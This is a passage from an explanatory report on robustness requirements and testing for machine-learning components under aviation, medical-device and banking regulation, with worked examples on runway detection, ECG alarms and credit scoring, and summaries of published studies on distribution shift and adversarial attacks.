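At 3 kilometres, a 3-metre offset produces a shift of only 1.5 pixels, so requiring 3-metre accuracy there would be five times as strict for the network. The team therefore allows an error of 15 metres at that distance, which is again 7.6 pixels. It allots up to 5 pixels to the network and the rest to errors in the camera's mounting and the runway map.

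For DA-03, the team then sets the ODD:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the near end of the runway | 1 to 3 kilometres |
| Visibility | At least twice the distance to the far end |
| Runway | Paved and marked, free of snow |
| Picture brightness | 0.7 to 1.3 times the normal setting |
| Blur from vibration | Up to 2 pixels in bright daylight, 4 under thick cloud |

A fixed visibility limit of 5 kilometres would be too low. When the aircraft is 3 kilometres from the runway, the runway's far end is 5 kilometres away, and by the fog formula used for the stop sign, only about 5 per cent of the far end's contrast would reach the camera. Under the team's rule, 22 per cent reaches the camera at any distance.

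The blur limits come from the exposure time. If the camera shakes at 5 degrees per second, an exposure of 1/200 of a second blurs the image by 1.7 pixels. Under thick cloud the exposure time doubles, which doubles the blur.

The team now writes two properties. The network's error must stay within 5 pixels throughout the ODD, and changing only the brightness or blur within its range must not move the result by more than 2 pixels. For LM-02, the team also sets the maximum failure rate and the confidence level before training.

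For LM-11, the team trains the network ten times with different random starting values and slightly different data. If only one of the ten networks passes, it passed by luck and the learning process isn't repeatable.

For LM-12, it varies the brightness and blur of test pictures from every part of the ODD. It can also try to prove the second property for each test picture, treating brightness and blur as two variables, like fog density in the earlier example.

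For LM-13, the team looks for the worst combinations of sun angle, cloud and blur. It also shows the network images of snowy runways, motorways and taxiways, for which the network should report no usable runway. An attacker might lay out lights in a nearby field, so the team searches for patterns of lights that the network mistakes for a runway.

For IMP-09 and IMP-10, the team repeats the tests on the aircraft's computer. For example, if the trained network's largest error was 4.8 pixels and rounding the weights during conversion adds 0.3, the deployed network fails even though the trained one passed.

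### Trials by EASA and industry

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company, carried out the two CoDANN studies. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined a visual landing aid and produced the W-shaped process. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined a camera system that detects other aircraft. This study focused on deployment, explanations of the network's output and the system's safety assessment. Cima and colleagues conclude that a performance guarantee depends on checking in flight that the inputs match the distribution identified in development.

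These studies developed a method but did not certify a product. Daedalean built the traffic detector and co-wrote the report, which states that its contents create no expectation of future approval.

A larger project, MLEAP, tried out tools for EASA's objectives over two years. In MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis describe three use cases:

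| Use case | Disturbance or difficulty | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | Background noise, accents and fast speech | At most 10 per cent of words wrong |
| Finding damage on aircraft in pictures | Varied damage, such as dents and lightning strikes | 95 per cent accuracy |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | Imitating a large table exactly | A complete match with the table |

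The figures are targets, not measured results, and the speech target is weak for a safety function. If an instruction has 12 words and errors are independent, a system that gets 10 per cent of words wrong would make at least one mistake in 72 per cent of instructions. Many of these would be harmless, but "descend to eight thousand" and "descend to three thousand" differ by only one word. A safety requirement should therefore set a separate limit for errors in altitudes, headings and aircraft names.

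Developers need complete and representative data to support any claim about the whole ODD, but in MLEAP's experiments no tool could isolate the factors that determine whether a dataset has these qualities. Experts had to interpret the results, and the experiments on numerical representations of speech produced none that were useful. The MLEAP Consortium also notes that EASA's definition of "robustness" includes extreme, out-of-domain and adversarial inputs, while documents such as the ISO/IEC standards may use the word differently. A supplier's ISO/IEC test report might therefore not satisfy LM-13.

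In ForMuLA, a study published in 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. Engineers can state useful properties for such a network because, as in collision avoidance, each input has a physical meaning. For example, small sensor errors should change the estimate only slightly, and signs of greater wear should never increase it.

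### Europe's draft rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications based on its work on trustworthy AI. EASA says the specifications respond to the AI Act's chapter of requirements for high-risk systems, which include robustness. Detailed specifications are "soft law", so they don't bind companies as a regulation does. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that the consultation would last three months.

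This is the first of two planned proposals. The second, planned for 2026, would extend the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, these include the rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal among its recent work, but does not list a second proposal or a response to the comments on the first.

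In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, systems that use explicit rules or knowledge, and "advanced automation", which may operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August 2026.

Until final rules exist, the concept paper's limits matter most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components at level A or B. A company also can't claim a lower level for a component just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA won't currently accept components that continue to learn in service. The runway detector could therefore advise a pilot who can see the runway, if a failure would be no worse than level C, but it couldn't land an aircraft in fog by itself.

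### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap keeps AI within existing safety processes unless they are clearly inadequate. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with models that don't change in service, and it prefers to start with low-risk functions.

In an early case, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. They agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded this in an approved "issue paper" for the project. Cofer, who co-wrote this account, works for Collins.

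The function is at level D, since the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. It is also unusually easy to test, because the original algorithm can supply a correct answer for any input. A runway detector has no reference like this, so somebody has to establish the right answer for every test picture. The Collins case is therefore a useful model for the paperwork but weak evidence that the same methods would work for a camera-based system.

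Europe and the United States both hope to rely on an industry standard that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing together (ARP6983/ED-324). It was still in development when the draft European specifications went out for comment in 2025, so EASA had to propose its framework before industry had agreed on the detailed methods.

### One failure in a billion hours

For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic system failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C relies on strict development and testing of software rather than assigning it a failure rate. But a learned component makes errors even when the team has followed every step correctly, so the safety assessment needs its error rate.

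Under the sampling rule used earlier, the flying time needed to show each rate with 95 per cent confidence is:

| Worst effect | Software level | Highest rate per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

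EASA's initial limit of level C therefore roughly matches what a very large flight-test programme could show, provided the flights represent actual use and nobody changes the model during the year.

If the runway detector completes 100,000 independent approaches without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000 approaches. For one-hour flights with one approach each, this limit is 30,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Proofs about particular pictures don't show that the detector meets the allowed rate. Even for ACAS Xu, proofs about individual pieces of advice did not rule out collisions.

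A second instrument could catch the detector's errors, but it must miss no more than about one in 30,000 of them. To show this by testing alone, the team would need about 90,000 real detector failures, and the instrument would have to catch every one. The team would instead have to argue that the two fail for different reasons. A satellite receiver is a good candidate because low sun doesn't affect it. But if both systems take the runway's position from the same map, an error in the map could make both wrong at once.

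## What is required of medical devices?

Medical device law covers disturbed inputs indirectly, by requiring manufacturers to manage risks, control how they develop software and produce clinical evidence. It doesn't specify how much noise or blur a component must withstand, and it has no equivalent of aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours.

### Risk files, software classes and clinical studies

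Under ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard on risk management for medical devices, a manufacturer works out how a hazard could lead to harm and how likely that is. Suppose noise in ultrasound images hides a tumour in one examination in 10,000, and in one in ten of those cases nobody catches the mistake before the patient is harmed. Harm therefore occurs in one examination in 100,000. The manufacturer compares this rate, and the severity of the harm, with limits it has set itself, because the standard doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

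If the risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it, preferably with a safer design, such as a model trained on noisy images. The next choice is a protective measure, such as rejecting unreadable images. Warnings in the instructions are the last choice, and they offer weak protection here because a doctor can't act on a warning about "noisy images" without knowing how much noise is too much.

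IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) covers the software life cycle, from planning to maintenance. It puts software in class A if no injury is possible, B if non-serious injury is possible, and C if the software could contribute to death or serious injury. The manufacturer's software requirements cover the range and limits of each input, so they could include a figure for noise or blur. But the standard has the same weakness as DO-178C in aviation. It requires a detailed design of each class C software unit, and even a perfect description of a neural network's layers wouldn't reveal that the network misreads blurred scans.

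Clinical studies include ordinary disturbances only as often as they happen to occur. If 2 per cent of scans are blurred, a study of 500 patients contains about ten blurred scans, too few to show how well the software reads them.

Standards for particular devices can be more specific. The US standard for software that detects abnormal heart rhythms, ANSI/AAMI EC57, uses shared test recordings, some with added noise. It standardises how manufacturers test and report performance but does not set a pass mark.

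### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold in the United States. Its most detailed document on learned components is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance dated 7 January 2025. The draft still wasn't final in early October 2026. The FDA had put its completion on a lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. On 1 October 2026, it moved the guidance to its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version won't bind manufacturers, who may use any other approach that satisfies the law.

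Some software that supports doctors' decisions falls outside device law. But Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that this exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or patterns in signals. Software that reads scans or classifies electrocardiograms is therefore still a device.

Under the FDA's draft, manufacturers would assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as far as the risk justifies it. The FDA doesn't list the changes or say how large they should be. The most specific passage, on smartphone apps that examine skin, mentions shifted or rotated pictures, different light and random noise.

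The draft is much more precise about where the test data should come from. In general, the test sites should differ from the ones that supplied the training data, and three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Using separate sites helps catch models that rely on irrelevant features. If every melanoma photograph from a clinic includes a ruler, a model trained on those photographs can score well by detecting rulers, and test photographs from the same clinic won't expose the mistake.

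The FDA also wants separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A group can be small unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it, and results from a small group can reveal a very large problem but can't rule out a moderate one.

The manufacturer must set the pass mark for the main result in advance and allow for chance, which the draft ISO/IEC rule on performance drops does not do. If the target is to find 90 per cent of cases, a device that finds 92 out of 100 fails, because it could easily have beaten the target by chance, but one that finds 920 out of 1,000 passes.

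Devices built on generative AI can give different answers to the same input, so a tester has to run each unchanged input many times before attributing any difference to a disturbance. The FDA issued a discussion paper on these devices on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The paper isn't draft guidance and sets no expectations for now (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

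### Images the software refuses to read

Many devices check image quality first and reject poor images. This is a sensible fallback, but it can make a weak device look strong. The FDA describes two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more pictures. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients who have the disease:

| | Stricter app | More lenient app |
|---|---|---|
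| Pictures rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Cases found | 760 | 836 |
| Share found among accepted pictures | 95% | 88% |
| Share found among all patients | 76% | 84% |

The stricter app scores better on the pictures it accepts but finds 76 fewer patients. The FDA therefore recommends reporting how many cases the software rejects, and repeating the analysis counting them all as errors. Rejection rates can be high in practice. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that screened for diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. It rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images, and some patients then had to travel to a specialist elsewhere.

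### Attacks in the FDA's guidance

The FDA's general guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is final and dates from 3 February 2026. The 2025 draft covers the threats specific to learned models, including model evasion, poisoned training data and stolen models.

In the draft, the FDA asks for at least two kinds of security test: fuzz testing, which sends the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Neither necessarily includes a search for adversarial examples. An adversarial scan is a valid file, so fuzz testing might not produce one, and the experts might look only for weak passwords and open network ports. The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs as defences against evasion. A manufacturer that uses adversarial training should explain how it handles any loss of accuracy, but it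 should also test the defence with a gradient-based attack and report the results.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. Developers must follow the state of the art in risk management, information security and testing. The regulation also covers foreseeable outside influences, such as electrical interference, but gives no figures for them, so European manufacturers usually rely on ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 too.

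Most learned components that help with diagnosis need an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to check devices. This requirement also brings them under the AI Act's robustness duties from August 2028. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), published on 19 June 2025 by the groups that coordinate national policy on medical devices and on AI, gives official answers on how the AI Act and medical device law fit together. According to a summary by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system and technical file, as long as they meet both laws in full.

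This saves paperwork but doesn't specify what to test. The answers in *MDCG 2025-6* aren't legally binding, and the groups promise to keep updating them. Tamponi and colleagues name some of the disturbances a CT component may have to withstand, such as a different scanner model, a larger patient or a lower radiation dose. A notified body could reasonably ask for results on each of these, but different notified bodies don't have to ask for the same ones.

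### A different hospital, scanner or stain

Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 why testing at one hospital isn't enough. They trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using more than 158,000 images from three US sources. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

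A network trained on X-rays from two of the sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, but 0.815 on images from the third. At one of the training sources, a hospital, 34 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1 per cent at the other. Another network identified which of these two sources an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Guessing "pneumonia" for every image from the hospital with the higher rate would have scored 0.861. The first network may therefore have learned partly to recognise the hospital, which does not help it detect pneumonia in images from elsewhere.

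A new scanner can cause an even larger drop in accuracy. De Fauw and colleagues (2018) built a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans and decides how urgently a patient needs a specialist. It made errors in 5.5 per cent of cases on the type of scanner used for its training, but on another manufacturer's scanner it was wrong for 54 of 116 patients (46.6 per cent). The team fixed this fairly easily by retraining one part of the system on scans from the second machine, which reduced the errors to four of the 116. A hospital that changed scanners without checking the system could have received wrong referral decisions for nearly half its patients.

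Pathology laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a network on lymph-node slides from three hospitals to detect tumour in small patches. It was right 93.2 per cent of the time on other slides from those hospitals and 70.3 per cent of the time at a new hospital; random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy at the new hospital varied by several percentage points when they repeated the training with different random starting values, so a manufacturer that trains only once might get an unusually good or bad result.

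Larger models haven't removed the problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten pathology models that were trained on large collections of slides and that developers use to build other software. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. Biological features outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. When software built on these models confused two cancers, it tended to pick one that appeared in its training slides from the same centre.

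These studies aren't a random sample, since researchers are more likely to publish a large drop in performance than steady performance at a new site. Still, they show that good results at one site are weak evidence of good results at another. The FDA therefore has good reason to ask for evidence from separate sites, but past devices often lacked it. Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had allowed on the market. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for just over half of them, and fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex.

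### An electrocardiogram classifier, worked through

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Suppose a company builds a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when it detects a heart rhythm that needs an electric shock. The numbers in the monitor's requirement are invented, except for the survival figures.

The company first estimates the harm from a missed alarm. Chan and colleagues (2008) found that 39.3 per cent of US hospital patients who got a shock within two minutes of such a cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who waited longer. The difference is 17.1 percentage points, though the delay may not explain all of it. If it does, and if every missed alarm causes such a delay, each miss causes about 0.171 extra deaths on average. The company's risk policy allows at most two extra deaths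 per 1,000 episodes, so it permits at most 11 misses per 1,000 episodes (2/0.171, rounded down).

It then divides these misses between the conditions its monitors will meet:

| Condition | Range | Share of episodes | Required sensitivity | Misses per 1,000 episodes of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signal | – | 65% | 99.5% | 3.25 |
| Mains interference | 50 or 60 Hz, up to 0.5 millivolts | 20% | 99.2% | 1.6 |
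| Electrode movement | Recorded noise with up to a quarter of the signal's power | 10% | 96% | 4 |
| Missing electrode | Any one limb electrode detached | 5% | 96% | 2 |

The misses total 10.85. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous episodes for which the alarm sounds within ten seconds, early enough for staff to deliver a shock within two minutes.

Nearby wiring causes mains interference. A current of ten billionths of an ampere through electrodes whose resistance differs by 20,000 ohms produces 0.2 millivolts of interference. If an electrode dries out and the difference grows to 50,000 ohms, the interference reaches 0.5 millivolts, half the height of a typical heartbeat's main spike. A filter can remove most of this, but it may also distort the heartbeat signal, so the team should add the interference before the filter when testing. The team should test at both 50 Hz and 60 Hz, because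 a monitor tuned for Europe's 50 Hz could fail in the United States, which uses 60 Hz.

Noise from electrode movement is harder to filter out because it contains the same frequencies as the heart's signal. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a dangerous heart rhythm. Simple formulas don't imitate this noise well, so the team mixes in noise recorded from moving electrodes.

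Leads are rarely lost one at a time. A lead is the difference between the voltages at two or more electrodes, and three limb electrodes produce three limb leads. If the left-arm electrode falls off, two of the three are lost. A test that blanks one lead at a time would therefore be too easy, so the requirement refers to a detached electrode instead. If a second electrode falls off, the monitor must stop classifying and call a nurse.

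The company also allows at most one false alarm per patient per day under the same disturbances. This would be a big improvement on some conventional monitors. Drew and colleagues (2014) checked 12,671 rhythm alarms in intensive care and found that nearly 89 per cent were false. Nurses who hear that many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one.

To show 96 per cent sensitivity with the FDA's two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, the company needs to test 91 episodes without a miss. For 99.2 per cent it needs 460. Recordings of these rhythms are scarce, but the company can't reach 460 by adding ten kinds of noise to each of 46 episodes, because ten versions of the same episode aren't independent trials. The FDA warns that ignoring this dependence makes the confidence interval too narrow. The company also has to test combinations of noise, because a drying electrode can both pick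 up more interference and come loose.

### Altered tracings and altered slides

Han and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that classified single-lead ECGs as normal, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), another rhythm or noise. Ordinary gradient attacks added square steps that don't occur in real ECGs, so the researchers smoothed the changes until experts couldn't see them. The network then misclassified 74 per cent of the tracings it had classified correctly before. The researchers had full access to the network and the data. On a hospital ward, an attacker would have to alter the signal between the electrodes and the software, but someone who sends an insurer an ECG from their own watch could alter the file before sending it.

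Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of network that identify the type of kidney cancer on a slide. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels step by step, while transformers can compare distant parts of an image directly. Both had an AUC of about 0.96 on unaltered slides. Under the strongest of three gradient attacks, the convolutional network's AUC fell to about 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The transformer's AUC fell far less, and the researchers recommend transformers for pathology.

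The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Bai and colleagues (2021) found that convolutional networks could resist attacks on ordinary photographs as well as transformers did when both were trained the same way, so the difference may come from the training rather than the design. A manufacturer should test its finished model against attacks, whichever type it uses.

### Fraud, ransomware and the likelier threat

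Finlayson and colleagues (2019) argued that medicine gives people unusually strong reasons to fool a model. US doctors often earn more for more treatment, and insurers use software to decide which claims to pay. A clinic could alter a picture of a harmless mole so that the software classifies it as malignant, then charge for removing it. Finlayson and colleagues also described much cruder changes, such as rotating the picture or replacing one billing code with a similar one, and pointed out that people already choose codes to get paid.

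No model evasion attack on a medical device in clinical use appears to be publicly documented. The FDA lists such attacks as possible but cites no case. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, because an error caused by one altered scan would look like an ordinary mistake, and few hospitals keep the evidence needed to tell the difference.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until somebody pays, has already harmed patients. In June 2024 it disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. Fraud is also common and doesn't require adversarial examples. In June 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against 324 people in connection with $14.6 billion in alleged false claims. The largest scheme used stolen identities to bill for equipment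 such as urinary catheters.

A hospital with a limited security budget should spend most of it on backups, updates and network access. Some of this spending also protects the model. An attacker who can change pixels in a stored scan can usually replace the whole scan with another patient's, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Mirsky and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to add or remove lung tumours in CT scans. Nearly all of the altered scans fooled radiologists who didn't know about the tampering. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, which would expose all three kinds of change.

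A fingerprint can't help if the attacker takes the picture and chooses the angle or the light. That is the most plausible form of the mole fraud, and device law may not cover the insurer's model that it targets. US law excludes software that only handles billing and claims from the definition of a medical device, so the model could decide thousands of claims a day without any of the tests that the FDA recommends.

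## What is required of banks?

Errors in a bank's model cost people money or keep them from getting credit rather than injuring them, so the model isn't safety-critical in the usual sense. The same error at many banks can also threaten financial stability.

Much of safety engineering still applies to banks. A bank can state an operating domain, a perturbation set, a metric and a threshold, and it can often derive the threshold from the harm an error causes more directly than a carmaker can. For example, if a missed fraud costs a bank €200 and wrongly holding a payment costs €4, holding a payment is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 4/204, or about 2 per cent.

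That calculation includes only the bank's own costs, not the loss to someone who can't get a loan for the car she needs for work. Evidence takes longer to collect than in a car test, because a lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repays. A bank can hold capital against its models' errors, which has no equivalent for cars.

### What supervisors ask for

For fifteen years, US banks had guidance that came close to requiring robustness tests. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, in 2011. Banks were supposed to check how small changes in inputs affect a model's output, vary several inputs together, and try extreme values to find out where the model becomes unreliable.

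On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Its examples of tests include checking a model on data from later periods and comparing it with other methods, but not making small or extreme changes to inputs. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators won't criticize banks just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI.

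British guidance still mentions sensitivity tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Authority expects these banks to find each model's "operating boundaries", which resemble a car's operational design domain, and to restrict models that perform badly.

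In banking, "stress testing" can mean giving a model extreme inputs or using models to estimate whether the bank would survive a recession. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) concern the second kind. Since April 2026, banks that use their own capital models have had to assess their recession models against SS1/23 too.

Britain doesn't seem close to adopting more detailed rules on AI. In a 2026 letter from the Bank of England to the finance minister, Breeden and Woods reported that most participants in the Bank's AI discussions saw no need for them yet.

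Singapore issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The expected controls include testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that AI used for credit decisions needs stricter scrutiny. The consultation paper named prompt injection and data poisoning as risks, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025).

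The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding, but it covers the security and reliability of a bank's computer systems rather than the accuracy of its models. Banks must run yearly tests of systems that support important functions, and the largest must hire experts to simulate a realistic attack at least once every three years.

| Document | Small input changes | Extreme conditions | Monitoring | Attackers | Status in October 2026 |
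|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US) | Yes, including several at once | Extreme input values | Yes, with a review at least yearly | Only unauthorised changes to code | Withdrawn |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Not named | Not named | Yes | Not named | In effect, not enforceable |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Yes | Plausible changes in the economy or customers | Yes, including sensitivity tests | Not named | In effect since May 2024 |
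| DORA (EU) | No | Scenario tests of computer systems | Of computer systems | Penetration tests of computer systems | Binding since January 2025 |
| Singapore's guidelines | General duty to test | General duty to test | Yes | Cybersecurity controls | Issued; testing and monitoring expected from October 2028 |

None of these documents clearly calls for a bank to search for a realistic loan application or payment that would fool its model. As with altered road signs, the security testers and the team that validates the model may each leave this search to the other. US banks should keep the tests in SR 11-7 even though their regulators have withdrawn it, and every bank should also search for deceptive inputs.

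### Two changes to one loan application

Attacks designed for images work badly on an application form. Fields have types and ranges, and some depend on others. An applicant can change some fields but not others, and each change has a cost. Here is an invented application for a €12,000 loan at 8 per cent interest:

| Field | Original | Feasible change | Infeasible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €3,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
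| Other monthly debt payments | €600 | €600 | €600 |
| Term (36 or 60 months) | 36 | 60 | 36 |
| Monthly instalment | €376 | €243 | €360 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 32.5% | 28.1% | 32.5% |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The feasible change is a request for a longer loan, which lowers the instalment and the debt share but adds about €1,060 in interest. The other change is infeasible because an applicant can't miss 1.6 payments or alter a credit bureau's record of missed payments. Its instalment also doesn't match the term, and its debt share doesn't match the instalment.

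Suppose a tester scales every field from 0 to 1 and allows changes of up to 0.05, as if the fields were pixels. If missed payments range from 0 to 10 and instalments from 0 to €1,000, the infeasible change moves these fields by 0.04 and 0.016, so the test includes it. The feasible change moves the term from one end of its range to the other, so the test excludes it.

A better perturbation set contains every altered application that obeys the rules linking the fields, changes only fields the person can change, and costs no more than a stated budget to produce. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) bases attacks and defences on such budgets. A thief who can gain €300 from a stolen card would lose money by spending €400 to evade detection, but would profit from the same evasion on a payment of €5,000. A bank can therefore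 require stronger protection for larger payments.

### Attacks on credit and fraud models

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi et al., 2020) tested a major bank's system for approving overdrafts. Standard attacks produced many applications that fooled the model, but all of them were impossible because they broke domain rules. A bank that ran only these attacks and discarded the impossible applications would have found no successful attacks and might have declared the model robust.

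The researchers then wrote a search for applications that would fool the model, obey the rules and obtain the largest possible overdraft. The search repeatedly alters a group of applications and keeps the ones that best meet these goals. It found thousands of valid applications that fooled the model. After the researchers retrained the model on these examples, their attack failed. This is encouraging, but the image defences described earlier also resisted familiar attacks before failing against new ones.

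*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to four domains, including credit. Its attacks succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time where existing methods found no feasible example. Retraining helped defend against the attacks, as did adding fields calculated from other fields, which forces an attacker to keep more values consistent.

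Attacks on fraud models have been just as successful. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella and colleagues (2021) adapted image attacks to data in which fraud is rare and made the changes harder for a human investigator to notice. The adapted attacks succeeded every time, and a trial on a production system also suggested a serious threat.

Keeping a fraud-detection model secret may protect a bank less than it hopes. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati and colleagues (2020) used two real bank datasets to simulate attackers who built substitute models. Depending on the detector, 60 to 100 per cent of the attacks evaded detection. Knowing more about the target made little difference unless the attacker knew everything.

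The largest comparison is *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which covers more than 200 neural networks, seven kinds of defence and five datasets. One dataset contains about 1.2 million loans from the US company LendingClub. The benchmark's attack follows the gradient and, where that fails, runs a slower evolutionary search. In an earlier paper on four of these uses, the same attack reduced accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points. Networks that did about equally well on ordinary loan applications had very different accuracy under attack, so a bank can't choose a robust model by its ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training usually helped, but the amount varied widely between networks.

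Newer models have the same weakness. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani and colleagues, 2025) tested models that make predictions for a new table without being retrained on it. Small, feasible changes to the inputs considerably reduced their accuracy. Attackers could also use these models to create inputs that fooled conventional tree-based models.

That last result matters because many lenders use tree-based models or simple scorecards, which *TabularBench* doesn't cover, so its rankings are weak evidence about a typical bank's model. The laboratory attackers may also have advantages over real ones. Someone who can submit one application a month can't run thousands of queries, although a thief with many stolen cards can make many small test transactions.

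Some of the most expensive frauds don't alter the model's inputs. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, reported that criminals tricked British customers into sending them about £450 million in 2024. The real customer makes these payments, often from their usual phone, so most of the data the model receives is accurate. A fraud model could therefore pass every test in this section and still miss this kind of fraud.

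### More missed payments must never help

Monotonicity is a good requirement for credit models. If two applications differ only in the number of missed payments, the one with more missed payments must not receive the better score.

A model trained on a small sample can readily break this rule. Suppose 30 of 200 past customers with four missed payments defaulted (15 per cent), but only 4 of 40 with five missed payments did (10 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, yet a model that follows the data would predict a lower risk of default for a customer who missed a fifth payment.

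Developers can prove monotonicity for every possible credit application, whereas most proofs for image networks cover one picture at a time. In a scorecard, they only have to check that the points never rise as missed payments increase. Many tree-based models add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. If no tree's output rises when missed payments increase, the total can't rise either, and common software can enforce this condition on each tree during training.

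The monotonicity requirement has to account for dependencies between fields. Suppose the model uses both the number of missed payments and the number of months since the last one. A new missed payment raises the first number and resets the second to zero, so a test that changes only the first describes a customer who can't exist. Monotonicity is also wrong for some fields. For example, a person with no credit accounts and a person with thirty may both be riskier than a person with four.

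Under a related rule in US lending law, a scoring system may use age, but can't use it to treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the most favoured younger group.

Applicants can still get a better score from a monotonic model by lying, for example by hiding a missed payment. But the bank knows whether an applicant would have to overstate or understate a number to benefit, so it can get that number from a credit bureau instead.

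### Rounding and missing fields

Rounding a monthly income from €2,990 to €3,000 should hardly change a credit score, but a decision tree that splits applicants at €3,000 may change it sharply. The bank could require that rounding income to the nearest €50 change the estimated probability of default by at most 0.2 percentage points. It can't require that the decision never change, because any model with a cut-off treats some nearly identical applicants differently. It could have a person review applications close to the cut-off.

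A field may be missing by accident or because someone deliberately left it out. If a credit bureau's connection fails, the missed-payment field will be empty for everyone who applies during the outage. In the training data, an empty field may have meant that the applicant had no credit history, so the model could score thousands of people wrongly in the same direction. The bank should test for this by deleting the field from complete applications, and pause automatic decisions if too many fields are empty.

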